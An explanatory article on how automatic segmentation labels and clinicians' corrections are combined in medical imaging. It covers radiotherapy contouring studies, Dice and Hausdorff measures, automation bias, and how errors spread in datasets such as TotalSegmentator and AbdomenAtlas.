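# How doctors' corrections and automatic labels are combined in medical image annotation

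## Labels made by people, by machines and by both

Medical image annotation means attaching information, called labels or annotations, to a scan, X-ray or microscope slide. For example, a radiologist might trace the edge of a liver on a CT scan, or a pathologist might record what share of the cells in a tissue sample are cancerous. People used to make all labels by hand. Now software drafts many of them, and a clinician corrects whatever looks wrong.

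A segmentation mask is a very detailed label that records whether each pixel (or voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent) belongs to a given structure. The edge of the mask is usually called a contour in radiotherapy. Other labels contain much less detail, such as a box around a suspicious area, a point on a dividing cell, a grade for the wear in a knee joint or a percentage of tumour cells. More detailed labels take more expert time. In *Mammography datasets and artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection*, the label that takes the least time is a single category for the whole mammogram, which doesn't show where the lesion is. A box shows its rough position, and only a pixel mask shows its shape.

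One of the two purposes of these labels is to build software. Developers train a program on labelled images, then score it against labels that they treat as correct, the reference standard (many papers call it "ground truth"). *Data annotation and its evaluation in artificial intelligence-based anatomy recognition* (Delvaux, Elmaleh and colleagues, 2026) discusses software that highlights nerves on ultrasound for anaesthetists, and points out that the same kind of reference serves for training and for testing. A choice about how to annotate therefore affects both what the software learns and how it is scored. If annotators mark only the pixels they are sure of, the software will raise few false alarms but may miss some nerves. If they also mark the plausible pixels, it will find more nerves but also more false candidates, which a novice may struggle to sort out. The paper leaves open which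 policy is better.

The other purpose of labelling is to treat a patient. In radiotherapy, staff outline the tumour and the healthy organs around it on a CT scan, then work out the angles and strengths of the beams. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023) describes this sequence. A wrong label can directly harm the patient. If the tumour outline is too small, part of the cancer may not get the full dose, and if an organ outline is misplaced, staff may misjudge how much radiation the organ will receive.

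### Why software draws first and a person still checks

The main reason to have software draft the labels first is to save time. Søbstad, Sulen and colleagues (2025), in *Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring*, timed dosimetrists, the staff who plan radiation doses, as they outlined organs in 20 patients with head and neck cancer. Outlining by hand took a median of 55 minutes per patient, while reviewing and adjusting the software's outlines took 17. Processing and importing the software's output added about 10 minutes, so the net saving was roughly half. For ten organs, *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk* reports 21.2 minutes by hand, 20 seconds for the software alone, and 9.25 minutes once a person had checked and adjusted the result, almost all of it the person's work.

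*A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* (Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues, 2026) followed 626 patients through eight English radiotherapy departments. The median time for drawing the organs fell from three days by hand to the same day with software. Contour review still finished a median of seven days after the scan with either method, because departments held review sessions at fixed, pre-booked times. Clinical oncologists reviewed every hand-drawn set, but they were the first reviewers for only 38% of the software's sets, while dosimetrists were the first reviewers for 43%.

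The same evaluation shows why departments still review software outlines. Of 396 sets, reviewers judged that 15.9% needed no edits, 64.4% minor ones, 16.2% moderate ones and 3.5% major ones. Departments can't know in advance which sets will be among the roughly one in five that need more than minor edits.

Software that outlines one organ well may outline another badly. Heggebø, Hellebust and colleagues (2026), in *Radiotherapy quality assurance in the PRO-GLIO trial*, ran contouring software on the scan of a brain tumour patient and compared its outlines with those agreed on by five specialists. For the brainstem, the two volumes were nearly equal, at 27.6 and 27.7 cubic centimetres. For the right tear gland, the software marked 0.02 cubic centimetres and the specialists marked 0.36.

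### How much people disagree

Outlines are not simple to check, because not every structure has one correct outline that any competent doctor could recognise. Doctors' outlines of the same image differ, often by a lot, which is called inter-observer variability.

PRO-GLIO, the trial behind the tear gland figures, compares two forms of radiotherapy for a type of brain tumour at 12 hospitals in Norway and Sweden. Before enrolling patients, each hospital had to outline the same practice case. Ten experienced specialists outlined the tumour without any safety margin, and their volumes ranged from 24 to 75 cubic centimetres. The agreed reference was larger than all ten, at 76.5 cubic centimetres. Five specialists had made that reference by each outlining the case alone, then meeting to go through the scan slice by slice until they agreed on one version. In their separate outlines, the volumes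 of some organs had differed by a factor of up to four.

Much of this disagreement is about what a structure includes, and little of it comes from unsteady hands. In *Interobserver Variation Within Planning Target Volume and Organs at Risk*, Baier, Koelbl and colleagues (2026) asked ten senior radiation oncologists to outline structures in the same patient with throat cancer, and traced the differences to how the doctors interpreted the anatomy. For the inner ear, one doctor outlined the whole dense part of the skull bone that houses it, while another marked a small central patch on two slices. *IMA++* (2025), a collection of skin lesion photographs with outlines from several annotators, contains 23 images in which different people's outlines do not overlap at all.

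This makes it hard to judge software by its distance from the reference alone. If a program differs from the agreed outline about as much as a typical expert does, the difference may reflect normal variation between experts rather than an error.

### The Dice coefficient

The usual measure of agreement between two masks is the Dice coefficient. Call the masks A and B, and let |A| stand for the number of voxels in A. The overlap, written A∩B, consists of the voxels that belong to both. Then:

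Dice = 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|)

The Dice score of two masks is twice the number of voxels they share, divided by the total number of voxels in both. If one mask has 100 voxels, the other has 80 and they share 72, the score is 144/180, or 0.80. Identical masks score 1, and masks with no voxel in common score 0. For the brain tumour in PRO-GLIO, the ten specialists' outlines had a median Dice score of 0.85 against the agreed reference, ranging from 0.47 to 0.97.

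Dice combines two kinds of error into a single number, although the difference between them matters a great deal to a patient. In the worked example, 28 voxels of the larger mask lie outside the smaller one, and 8 voxels of the smaller mask lie outside the larger. If the larger mask is the true tumour, the smaller one misses 28 voxels of cancer and wrongly includes 8 voxels of healthy tissue.

Dice also depends on the size of the structure. An outline drawn 1 mm too tight all the way round gives a Dice of 0.94 for a ball 50 mm across but 0.68 for a ball 10 mm across, because a thin rim makes up far more of a small object. The PRO-GLIO outlines show this effect. The median Dice was 0.92 for the brainstem and 0.49 for the right cochlea, an inner-ear structure with a volume of a fraction of a cubic centimetre. The gap between the specialists' edges and the reference edge was still about the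 same for both, at 2.7 mm for the brainstem and 2.5 mm for the cochlea.

Those last figures come from the 95th percentile Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart two edges lie, ignoring the most extreme 5% of points. Researchers often report it beside Dice for this reason. Baroudi and colleagues cite evidence that surface agreement within a tolerance of 1 to 3 mm is a better predictor than Dice of whether a clinician will accept an outline. For grades and categories, where these measures don't apply, researchers usually report a kappa statistic, which adjusts the share of matching answers for matches expected by chance.

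### Four ways of combining the two kinds of label

In the simplest arrangement, which is routine in radiotherapy, software draws a label and a clinician edits it with a digital brush and eraser. An automatic label that a person sees before giving their own is called a pre-annotation, and whatever the person changes in it is a correction. Any part the clinician doesn't change goes into the final label as the software drew it.

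An annotator can also correct an outline by marking the software's mistakes instead of repairing the edge by hand. The annotator clicks on a part the software missed or scribbles over a part it wrongly included, and the software redraws the whole outline using that mark as extra input. This saves a good deal of manual drawing, but one click can shift the edge somewhere the annotator was not looking, so the outline needs to be checked again after each redraw.

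Label fusion combines several labels into one. The labels may come from doctors, programs or both. Under a majority vote, a voxel belongs to the final mask if more than half of the labels include it. Other methods, of which STAPLE is the best known, give more weight to sources they estimate to be more reliable. The choice of method affects the final mask even when the labels are the same. When *IMA++* applied a majority vote and STAPLE to its skin lesion outlines, the two results overlapped with an average Dice of 0.86.

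In adjudication, another reader or a panel settles a disagreement. This takes more expert time than a vote, but somebody looks at the image again with the disputed spot in mind. The organisers may blind the adjudicator by hiding which label came from software or what the earlier readers decided, so that the adjudicator judges only the image.

Projects mix these kinds of label. *A CT Dataset with RECIST Measurements and Comprehensive Segmentation Masks* describes scans of 22 patients with tumours. For the 14 patients whose scans were meant for training software, a trainee radiologist drew a box around each tumour, a program named MedSAM turned the box into a mask, trainees corrected the mask, and two experienced radiologists finalised it. For the 8 test patients, the two radiologists drew everything from scratch and resolved disagreements by discussion. This split makes sense because, if the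 test labels had begun as MedSAM's drafts, any mistake the radiologists overlooked would have become part of the reference, and a program's identical mistake would have been scored as correct.

### Automation bias, anchoring and over-reliance

A correction only helps if the person notices the error and fixes all of it. Three terms describe how this fails, and writers often use them loosely, but an example can show how they differ. A tumour is 40 mm across, and the software's outline of it is 32 mm across. If the tumour is roughly round, the outline leaves out about half its volume, though the difference may look minor on a screen. An oncologist then has to review the outline.

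The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output "while discounting contradictory information". In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) separate two kinds of error that result from it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, an oncologist finds tumour inside the software's 32 mm outline and never looks hard at the tissue outside it, so she misses the rest of a 40 mm tumour. In an error of commission, a person adopts a wrong output without weighing it properly. The clearest case is an oncologist who has already correctly measured the tumour at 40 mm, then shrinks her own outline to match the software's.

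Anchoring is a subtler bias, in which a starting value pulls people's later estimates towards it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that this happens even when the starting value is irrelevant. Suppose an oncologist would draw an outline 40 mm across on a blank scan, but is given an automatic outline of 32 mm. If she is anchored, she may see that it is too small and move the edge outwards, but stop at 36 mm. A record of her work would include a correction, although half of the 8 mm error would remain.

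*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice from an AI system and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Over-reliance describes an outcome, so an oncologist who approves the 32 mm outline has over-relied on the software whether she trusted it blindly or was in a hurry. Automation bias is one of several possible causes. The anchored oncologist who stopped at 36 mm doesn't fit either definition well, because she neither accepted nor rejected the advice, and a study that counts only acceptances would miss her case.

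Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* that doctors may sometimes knowingly leave a small error in an automatic outline because they judge the outline good enough and the effect on the dose negligible. That could be sound judgement for an error of a millimetre at the edge of the bladder, but it would be hard to defend for an error of half a tumour. The finished outline alone doesn't show whether a doctor left an error deliberately or overlooked it.

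How a study collects its labels therefore affects whether it can detect over-reliance on AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a person's first answer was right, the AI's advice was wrong, and the person then switched. It excludes cases where the two agreed from the start, because these give no evidence of influence. If an oncologist would have drawn 32 mm unaided and the software suggested the same, it did not change her answer. To tell whether the software influenced her, researchers need the outline she would have drawn without help. Clinics rarely have one, because drawing it would take the time the software is meant to save.

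## TotalSegmentator: correct the machine's labels, then retrain on them

The oncologist in the earlier example corrects one outline for one patient, but developers who build training datasets often train the next version of the software on the corrected labels. Any error left in them can then spread to every scan that the new version labels. A team at University Hospital Basel worked this way when it built TotalSegmentator, a free program that marks most of the large structures in the body on a CT scan. *TotalSegmentator* (Wasserthal, Breit and colleagues, 2022) describes the program and its training data, 1,204 CT scans from ordinary hospital work with masks for 104 organs, bones, muscles and blood vessels. If every scan had shown all 104 structures, the team would have needed 125,216 masks, far too many to draw by hand.

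### How the loop worked

The annotators first drew structures by hand on five scans and trained a network on them using nnU-Net, a program that configures and trains a segmentation network for whatever dataset it receives. The network then drafted masks for more scans, and the annotators corrected the drafts where they saw a need. They trained a new network when 20 scans had finished labels and another at 100, and the last of these drafted the remaining scans for the annotators to check. For ribs and vertebrae, the annotators corrected the output of existing public models instead of drawing the first few scans by hand.

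Each round of correction and retraining makes the next one faster. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2022) timed a similar loop for the liver and spleen in *Rapid Model Transfer for Medical Image Segmentation via Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Update*. A network trained on public scans produced draft masks for patients at a hospital in Jilin, China, and a radiologist with more than ten years of experience corrected them. The first 15 scans took about 14 minutes each. Retraining on only those 15 raised the Dice score for the liver from 0.79 to 0.91, and over the whole process the time per scan fell to about a minute and a half.

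Editing time may have fallen because the drafts improved, because the radiologist came to trust them, or both. The Dice scores don't settle this, because the radiologist made the labels for the 57 test scans by correcting a late network's drafts. TotalSegmentator's test labels are also corrected drafts.

The new network is trained to match the finished labels as closely as possible, including the parts that the annotator left as the software drew them. Training gives the same weight to a voxel that an expert studied for a minute and one that nobody looked at. Unchanged labels therefore count as ground truth, and over most of each scan the new network learns to reproduce the old one's output.

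The Basel team kept correcting labels after the first release. Version 2, from 2023, covers 117 structures, and its developers increased the number of training scans from 1,139 to 1,559, partly by adding scans on which the earlier version had failed. They also fixed some consistent errors, such as a heart muscle mask that was always slightly out of place. The public release, University Hospital Basel's *Dataset with segmentations of 117 important anatomical structures in 1228 CT images* (2023), has the improved labels but not the additional training scans. The developers listed the remaining problems, including a small part missing from every rib at the end nearest the spine.

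### One missed error, two rounds later

The missing rib end can illustrate how an error passes through the loop. The account below is hypothetical, since nobody recorded how the real gap arose.

Suppose the model that drafts the initial rib masks ends each one a few millimetres short of the joint with the spine. An annotator checking 20 of these scans repairs a mask that has leaked into a neighbouring rib, which is easy to see. She leaves the inner ends alone because the gap is small and looks the same on all 24 ribs. The scans then go into training with the missing bone labelled as background. Training penalizes the new network whenever it labels that bone as rib, which pushes it to stop short too.

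In the second round, that network drafts labels for another 80 scans, and each rib stops short again. The annotator now has even less reason to object, because the gap appears in every label she has approved. The dataset has 2,400 rib ends, and nobody has made a decision about any of them. If she extended the ribs to the joint in one scan, the next network would have 24 examples with the joint and 2,376 without it. A network that drew the whole bone would also score lower if the test labels had the same gap. A complete 10 ml rib scored against a label that leaves out 1 ml gets a Dice score of 0.95, while an exact copy of the faulty label gets 1.

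Not every missed error spreads like this. If the annotator overlooks a leak into the neighbouring rib in one scan out of 20, the network will probably not learn the mistake, because the other 19 scans are labelled correctly. Xu, Navarro and colleagues (2025), in *CADS*, draw the same distinction between random and systematic errors in automatic labels. Averaging the output of several networks reduces random errors but does much less for errors that all the networks share, which somebody has to notice and correct.

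### Six models on the same chest scans

Giebeler, Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested whether such errors show up in finished software (*In search of truth*, 2026). They ran six free models on chest CTs from the US National Lung Screening Trial. Two were versions of TotalSegmentator (1.5 and 2.6). Other groups had trained or fine-tuned two more, Auto3DSeg and MultiTalent, on TotalSegmentator's public data. The fifth, MOOSE, was trained on a separate set of 1,683 scans. The sixth was CADS, which Xu and colleagues trained on 22,022 scans, including TotalSegmentator's scans with refined labels.

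The scans had no reference labels, so the researchers measured agreement instead. For each structure they took the voxels that every model had included, called this the consensus, and compared each model's mask with it. Because the consensus C lies inside every mask M, the Dice formula becomes:

Dice = 2|C| / (|M| + |C|)

Smaller masks score higher, whether or not they are correct. One model's error can also lower every model's score. If a single model labels the bone next to the eighth thoracic vertebra as that vertebra, the consensus is almost empty and all six models score near zero. A low score therefore indicates which structure to check, but not which model is wrong. Giebeler and colleagues visually inspected the structures that scored below 0.90, and an expert with radiology training reviewed selected findings.

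| Structure | Dice, all models | Dice, after leaving some models out | Main reason for the low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung lobes | above 0.95 | not needed | none |
| Heart | 0.75 to 0.90 | above 0.95 without CADS | CADS defines the heart more narrowly |
| Ribs 3 to 6 | 0.65 to 0.95 | above 0.80 for CADS and MOOSE | errors in the other four models |
| Vertebrae T2 to T10 | 0 to 0.95 | above 0.90 for CADS and MOOSE | errors in the other four models |

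The heart result is a disagreement about definitions, like the ones between doctors over the inner ear, but the rib and vertebra results are errors. All four models trained on TotalSegmentator's data sometimes included parts of neighbouring ribs in a rib's mask. In one patient, the mask for the left sixth rib included a piece of the seventh. The four models also merged vertebrae or gave them the wrong number. CADS and MOOSE made no drastic errors of this kind in the vertebrae.

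The same four models left a visible gap between the ribs and the spine. CADS left a smaller gap, and only MOOSE extended the rib into the joint. This is the study's strongest sign that models inherited errors from TotalSegmentator's labels, because the gap is the same in all four and matches a fault that TotalSegmentator's developers had listed in those labels. Combining the six models by majority vote would not have closed the gap, because four of them left out the end of the rib.

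The mixed-up ribs are weaker evidence because the four models made different mistakes on the same patient, so they were not simply reproducing one faulty pattern. Neighbouring ribs look much alike, and Wasserthal and colleagues had already named confusion between them as a typical failure of their program. Inconsistent training labels may have kept the networks from learning a clear boundary between one rib's number and the next. Giebeler and colleagues favour a similar explanation but did not retrain any model on cleaner labels to test it.

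The sample is also very small, with 18 image series from nine scanning sessions with four patients. All four patients are white, and two of them account for 12 of the series. MOOSE's lead developer had originally picked the scans to demonstrate MOOSE. CADS had an advantage too, because its training data included 7,172 scans from the same lung screening trial. The study is good evidence that these faults exist in widely used models, but it doesn't reliably show how often they occur or which model is best.

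### How the CADS team refined the labels

Xu and colleagues ran into the problem when they tried to build on existing labels. Only 21% of their 22,022 scans came with any annotations, mostly of one or two structures. They trained networks on the labelled scans, with TotalSegmentator contributing the most structures, and used those networks to label everything else. There were too many scans to check by hand, so they automated part of the checking.

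The team checked the shapes of the automatic masks with a network trained on trusted masks to reproduce the normal shapes of organs. The network redrew each automatic mask as closely as it could, and a mask that it redrew badly probably had an abnormal shape, such as a liver broken into fragments. The team then trained a network on each of three training sets, one of which left out the worst 10% of scans. For each structure, they used the network that did best on held-out scans.

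A check like this finds masks that look different from the trusted ones, so it misses faults that the trusted masks share. A shape network trained on ribs without inner ends would treat the gap as normal anatomy. The check may also reject a correct mask of an organ deformed by disease, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They corrected the ribs separately, keeping the joint with the spine.

The CADS team also reviewed TotalSegmentator's test labels one structure at a time. Of 4,597 labels, they judged 3,002 reliable. They left the other 35% out of their main comparison as either wrong or too unclear to use, and radiologists corrected 72 of these for a second comparison. These judgments call for some caution because the reviewers were not blinded and were preparing to compare their own model with TotalSegmentator. However, Jakob Wasserthal, the first author of *TotalSegmentator*, is also an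 author of the CADS paper.

The CADS model beat TotalSegmentator by about 2.4 Dice points (on a scale of 100) across the structures both cover. Part of that gap may come from better labels and part from training on eighteen times as many scans from far more hospitals, but the comparison can't separate the two effects.

### Where corrected labels scored higher than an expert's own

Hand-drawn labels would not necessarily have been better. *Accelerating voxelwise annotation of cross-sectional imaging through AI collaborative labeling* (Dreizin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared them with corrected automatic labels on CT scans of 57 injured patients, 19 each with bleeding into the chest, the abdomen and the pelvis. One radiologist outlined the blood on every scan from scratch and also corrected masks drafted by nnU-Net, with at least two weeks between sessions. A second radiologist, with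 15 years of experience in trauma, then graded the masks from 1 to 9 without knowing how each was made.

The corrected masks averaged 8.4 and the hand-drawn ones 7.8. Correcting took a median of 69 seconds per scan, 8.7 times faster than the 602 seconds for drawing. The grader tried to tell uncorrected machine masks from the expert's on 18 patients and got 12 wrong. In one case the expert had missed some blood along the pelvic wall, and the grader mistook the omission for a machine error.

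The average hides a good deal of variation:

| Site of bleeding | Scans used to train the network | Machine alone | Machine, then corrected | Expert by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 77 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Abdomen | 130 | 7.7 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| Pelvis | 253 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.1 |

The gap between corrected and hand-drawn masks was statistically significant only in the abdomen. Corrections did not raise the average grade in the pelvis, but they raised it by more than a point in the chest, where the network had the fewest training scans.

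A higher average grade for corrected masks does not rule out harmful automation bias, although Dreizin and colleagues argue that it does. The expert could still have accepted a bad draft on a few scans, and a blinded grader can overlook the same plausible-looking error that the expert overlooked. The study does show that an expert's unaided outline is a weak standard for a task like this one, where the blood is irregular and hard to tell from the tissue around it. In three examples from the researchers' earlier pelvic data, the expert had missed a small pool of blood or included a piece of bladder wall, while a network that had not trained on those scans labelled all three correctly.

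These results are compatible with the rib errors. Mistakes in hand-drawn outlines of blood tend to vary from scan to scan, so a network trained on a few hundred outlines can be more consistent than the person who drew them. A gap at the end of every rib is the same mistake each time, so it doesn't average out. The bleeding study also covered only one round of correction and one type of target per scan, and its expert knew the work was being studied. At 69 seconds per mask, checking all 125,216 of TotalSegmentator's masks would take about 2,400 hours.

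### Recording where a label came from

People who use a dataset need to know which labels a person drew and which a person only approved. DICOM, the standard format for hospital images, has a file type for masks. Each structure in such a file has standard codes that identify it, such as "lung" and "left", and references to the images it belongs to. It also has a required field for whether the mask was made manually, semi-automatically or automatically. For the last two, the file must include the algorithm's name.

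The field holds one value for the whole structure, so a liver mask that a doctor redrew almost entirely and one in which the doctor moved three voxels can both count as semi-automatic. It has no value for a mask that a doctor checked and left unchanged, and it records nothing about the labels used to train the algorithm. A rib drawn by hand to match the convention in earlier machine drafts would count as manual.

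Many research datasets lack even this much. All six models in the chest comparison write their masks in NIfTI, a simpler research format, so Giebeler and colleagues had to match the structure names to standard codes, partly by hand, before the comparison. Xu and colleagues dealt with the problem for one dataset by publishing their review of TotalSegmentator's test labels, including which ones they rejected, and the masks the radiologists corrected.

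## AbdomenAtlas and Taurus: choosing which automatic labels a person checks

When a dataset is too large for doctors to correct every mask, some developers use software to pick out the labels most likely to be wrong and send only those to a person. A team at Johns Hopkins University built AbdomenAtlas, a collection of labelled abdominal CT scans, this way. *AbdomenAtlas-8K* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version, which has 8,448 scans with masks for the spleen, liver, kidneys, stomach, gallbladder, pancreas, aorta and inferior vena cava. It reports that the work took three weeks. A senior radiologist revised about 400 scans, roughly 5% of the total.

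### From disagreement to a ranked list

The scans came from 16 public datasets, most of which had labels for only some of the eight structures, such as only the liver or only the kidneys. The team trained networks on the existing labels and used them to fill in the missing ones. It used three network designs (nnU-Net, U-Net and Swin UNETR), partly so that the labels would not reflect the biases of a single design.

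For each voxel and each organ, a network outputs a probability p between 0 and 1 that the voxel belongs to the organ. The team computed three scores from these probabilities:

- Inconsistency is the standard deviation of the three networks' probabilities.
- Uncertainty is the average of −p log p over the three networks. It is near zero when p is close to 0 or 1 and larger in between.
- Overlap is 1 if the voxel has a probability above 0.5 for two different organs, and 0 otherwise.

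The voxel's attention score is the sum of the three. The table shows the calculation for four invented liver voxels, using natural logarithms.

| Probability of liver from the three networks | Inconsistency | Uncertainty | Overlap | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, but one network also gives the kidney 0.60 | 0 | 0.09 | 1 | 1.09 |
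| 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |

Overlap outweighs the other measures because inconsistency can't exceed 0.47 and uncertainty can't exceed 0.37. This makes sense, since a voxel can't belong to both the liver and the kidney.

Software then colours each scan by attention score to make a map of the doubtful places. It also adds up the scores in each scan and ranks the scans by total. The radiologist uses the maps to revise the top 5%, and the team retrains the networks on the result, relabels all the scans and ranks them again. They repeat this until the top-ranked scan no longer needs changes. Qu and colleagues chose 5% partly because a plot of the totals showed a small group of scans far above the rest, and partly because that was as much revision as they had the resources for.

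### What the three weeks include

Qu and colleagues compare their three weeks with 30.8 years of drawing by hand, but that figure assumes an hour for every organ, or 480 minutes per scan. When the team timed two annotators, they needed about 230 minutes per scan, which would bring the total down to about 15 years. Allowing for the labels that the public datasets already had would reduce it further.

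The three weeks consist of 12.5 working days of revision, at 15 minutes a scan, and about 8.5 days of computing. This total excludes a final check in which two junior radiologists looked through the masks on all 8,448 scans, which would add about 140 hours even at one minute per scan. The method still saves a great deal of time, but people looked at every scan at least briefly. The 5% includes only the scans selected for revision using the ranking.

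### Errors on which the networks agree

The ranking assumes that the networks' predictions differ or are uncertain where a label is wrong. This assumption fails in the last row of the table, where all three networks wrongly leave the voxel out of the liver. Its attention score is 0.08, the same as that of a background voxel to which they correctly give the same low probability. A scan full of such errors would rank near the bottom of the list.

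The three networks probably share some errors because they learned from much the same labels. The team trained U-Net and Swin UNETR on the same 2,100 scans, and nnU-Net on 47 scans from one of the 16 datasets. Using three different designs does not protect against faults in the labels, such as the missing rib ends in the chest comparison.

Qu and colleagues tested the attention map on 1,000 scans from Johns Hopkins Hospital that the networks had not trained on and that radiologists had already labeled. On average, the map highlighted 93% of the regions where the networks' labels differed from the radiologists', and 81% of the regions it highlighted were real differences. Most errors therefore coincided with disagreement or uncertainty in the networks' predictions, which supports the method. The map did worst on the liver, where it missed 26% of the error regions. The test did not measure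 the ranking of scans, which also matters because no radiologist would see an error highlighted in a scan ranked 2,000th.

The method worked well for the aorta. The public datasets label it in different ways, so networks trained on the mixture drew it badly, with a Dice score of 0.72 on the Johns Hopkins scans. The map caught 98% of the aorta errors, and two rounds of revision and retraining raised the score to 0.84. The average over all structures rose only from 0.86 to 0.88, and the aorta accounted for about 70% of that gain. The networks disagree when their training labels conflict, but not when every label contains the same mistake.

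When the team assembled the final dataset, it gave original labels from public datasets priority over radiologists' revisions, and gave those revisions priority over the networks' output. A revision could therefore replace a faulty automatic label but not a faulty original one.

The two junior radiologists changed the labels on only 55 of the 8,448 scans in their final check, which suggests that few glaring errors remained. However, they could easily have missed a plausible error that all the networks shared, too.

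### What the later versions changed

*How Well Do Supervised 3D Models Transfer to Medical Imaging Tasks?* (Li, Yuille and Zhou, 2025) presents AbdomenAtlas 1.1, which covers 25 structures on 9,262 scans from 88 hospitals. The team kept the ranking but added more people. Six junior radiologists revised the networks' labels under the supervision of four senior radiologists, who then went through images of all the finished labels to fix major errors. The dataset also has labels for seven types of tumour and cyst, but these are automatic.

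Tumours are much harder to label automatically than organs. When Qu and colleagues ran their networks on 392 scans without tumours, the networks marked kidney tumours on 37 of them. In *BenchX*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), from the same Johns Hopkins group, applied review by disagreement to tumours. They assembled 85,355 abdominal scans to test software that detects pancreatic tumours, and each scan needed a label for whether it contains one. Two of the six collections, with about 15,000 scans, already had tumour outlines that experts had reviewed. For scans without such outlines, one model searched for tumour regions and another judged whether the scan as a whole contained a tumour. Radiologists looked at the scan and its written report only if the two models disagreed.

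If both models miss a tumour, the scan enters the benchmark as tumour-free, and a better program that finds the tumour is marked as giving a false alarm. The team reduced this risk, but didn't remove it, by setting the first model to mark anything remotely suspicious. Label errors may have affected the results. The best programs reached an F1 score, which accounts for both missed tumours and false alarms, of about 0.70 to 0.74 on three of the collections and only 0.30 to 0.35 on the other three. Both collections with expert outlines are in the higher-scoring group. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between hospitals, patients and scanning methods, which is plausible, but less reliable labels would also lower the scores.

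To find an error that several networks share, a team needs evidence from outside those networks, such as radiology reports, which doctors write after looking at the scan. Bassi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Report Supervision*, used a language model to extract the number, size and location of tumours from each report. They then trained a network to draw tumours that fit the description, using another network trained on AbdomenAtlas to mark where each organ lies. For example, if a report describes a 3 cm tumour in the head of the pancreas, training penalises the network for drawing nothing there. Adding reports raised both detection and overlap scores by up to 15% compared with training on masks alone. Reports also contain errors, and the same paper cites evidence that radiologists miss more than half of small pancreatic tumours on the first reading.

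### Finding an error and repairing it

An attention map marks doubtful places, but a radiologist still has to draw the better outline, and the correction reaches other scans only through retraining. *A2LC* (Jeon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tried a more direct way to spread corrections in photos of street scenes. It started from automatic labels and asked a person for the correct names of the objects whose labels were most likely to be wrong. A small network learned from the answers and relabeled similar objects elsewhere, for example other traffic lights labeled "traffic sign". The network changed a label only when it was at least 99% confident and no rare type of object was involved.

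Over five rounds, the labels' overlap with the correct ones rose from 51% to 85%. An earlier method with the same amount of human work reached 67%, though part of the gain came from a better choice of which objects to show the person. Renaming an object is simpler than redrawing an edge. For example, if the software has cut off the end of a pancreas, the correction for one patient can't be copied to the next.

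In medical projects, several programs can often label the same organ, so if one label is bad, another program may already have produced a good one to replace it. *Label Critic* (Bassi, Wu and colleagues, 2024) automates the choice between labels with a general-purpose model that handles both images and text. To compare two labels of the same organ, the tool overlays each in red on its own picture, which resembles a frontal X-ray, and prompts the model to pick the better label. It then repeats the comparison with the pictures in the opposite order. If the answer changes, or the model doesn't pick one, the case goes to a person.

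The model was much more accurate at choosing the better of two labels than at deciding whether a single label was correct. It chose the better label 93.5% of the time on a test set from AbdomenAtlas and 97.5% on one from Johns Hopkins Hospital. Its accuracy on single labels was at most 71.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

The higher accuracies exclude the cases sent to a person. They cover 776 of 1,450 labels in the AbdomenAtlas set and 2,212 of 2,808 in the hospital set, so the tool settled only about half of the first set by itself. Most labels in the AbdomenAtlas set were aortas, whose errors are often obvious, such as a missing arch at the top. The tool also found 188 errors in the hospital's hand-drawn labels, mostly aortas that the annotators had cut off below the arch. But it skips pairs of labels that overlap almost completely, so this check also misses mistakes that two programs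 share.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Label Quality Assessment for Medical Segmentation via a Vision-Language Judge*, removed the need for a second label. They trained a model on more than four million image-label pairs to predict the Dice score that a mask would get against a correct one. Across 142 structures, its predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.902, and the tool cut checking time by 70% per label. It could catch an error that several networks share, if the masks it learned to treat as correct didn't contain the same error. It only outputs a score, so somebody still has to repair the masks that score badly.

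### Taurus: a language model as the reviewer

*Taurus* (Hu and Sharma, 2026) uses a language model to find and repair errors in labels of the aorta, its branches and its aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges in the vessel wall. Segmentation networks and fixed rules first label the scan automatically. The language model then looks at images of the result, edits the labels with a limited set of commands, and marks the case "ok", "fixed" or "issue". "Issue" means that a person should look at the case.

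The comparison was with a free-form agent, a language model given only the scan and a place to write and run its own code. It has no trained segmentation network and must work out how to label the aorta from scratch. Hu and Sharma ran agents with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Hu and Sharma tested the outputs on six public datasets with 939 CT volumes, withholding the human labels. The datasets label different things, from 23 named vessels and zones in one to a single outline around the whole aneurysm in another. Hu and Sharma therefore converted each output to the dataset's own categories and scored it with a version of the Dice coefficient suited to those categories. The pooled figures mix these different scores, so they are only a rough summary.

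In the first version of Taurus, the language model reviewed 438 volumes and raised the median score on only two of the six datasets, by 0.013 and 0.022. Hu and Sharma treat differences below 0.040 on a single case as noise, because two reviews of the same case can differ by that much. The free-form Opus agent did better on most cases in four of the datasets, but it ran on only 30 volumes.

Hu and Sharma then read the records of what the free-form agents had done and built the most useful steps into the automated pass. For example, the agents measured how bright the blood was in each scan before deciding which voxels to count as blood, whereas the first version had used the same threshold for every scan. They tested the second version on 38 volumes that had played no part in its development. They had picked 26 of these because the first version had done badly on them and 12 because it had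 done about average. On these volumes, the new automated pass beat the old one by a median of 0.258. The language model's review then changed only 12 of the 38 labels and added almost nothing to the typical score.

### Question cards

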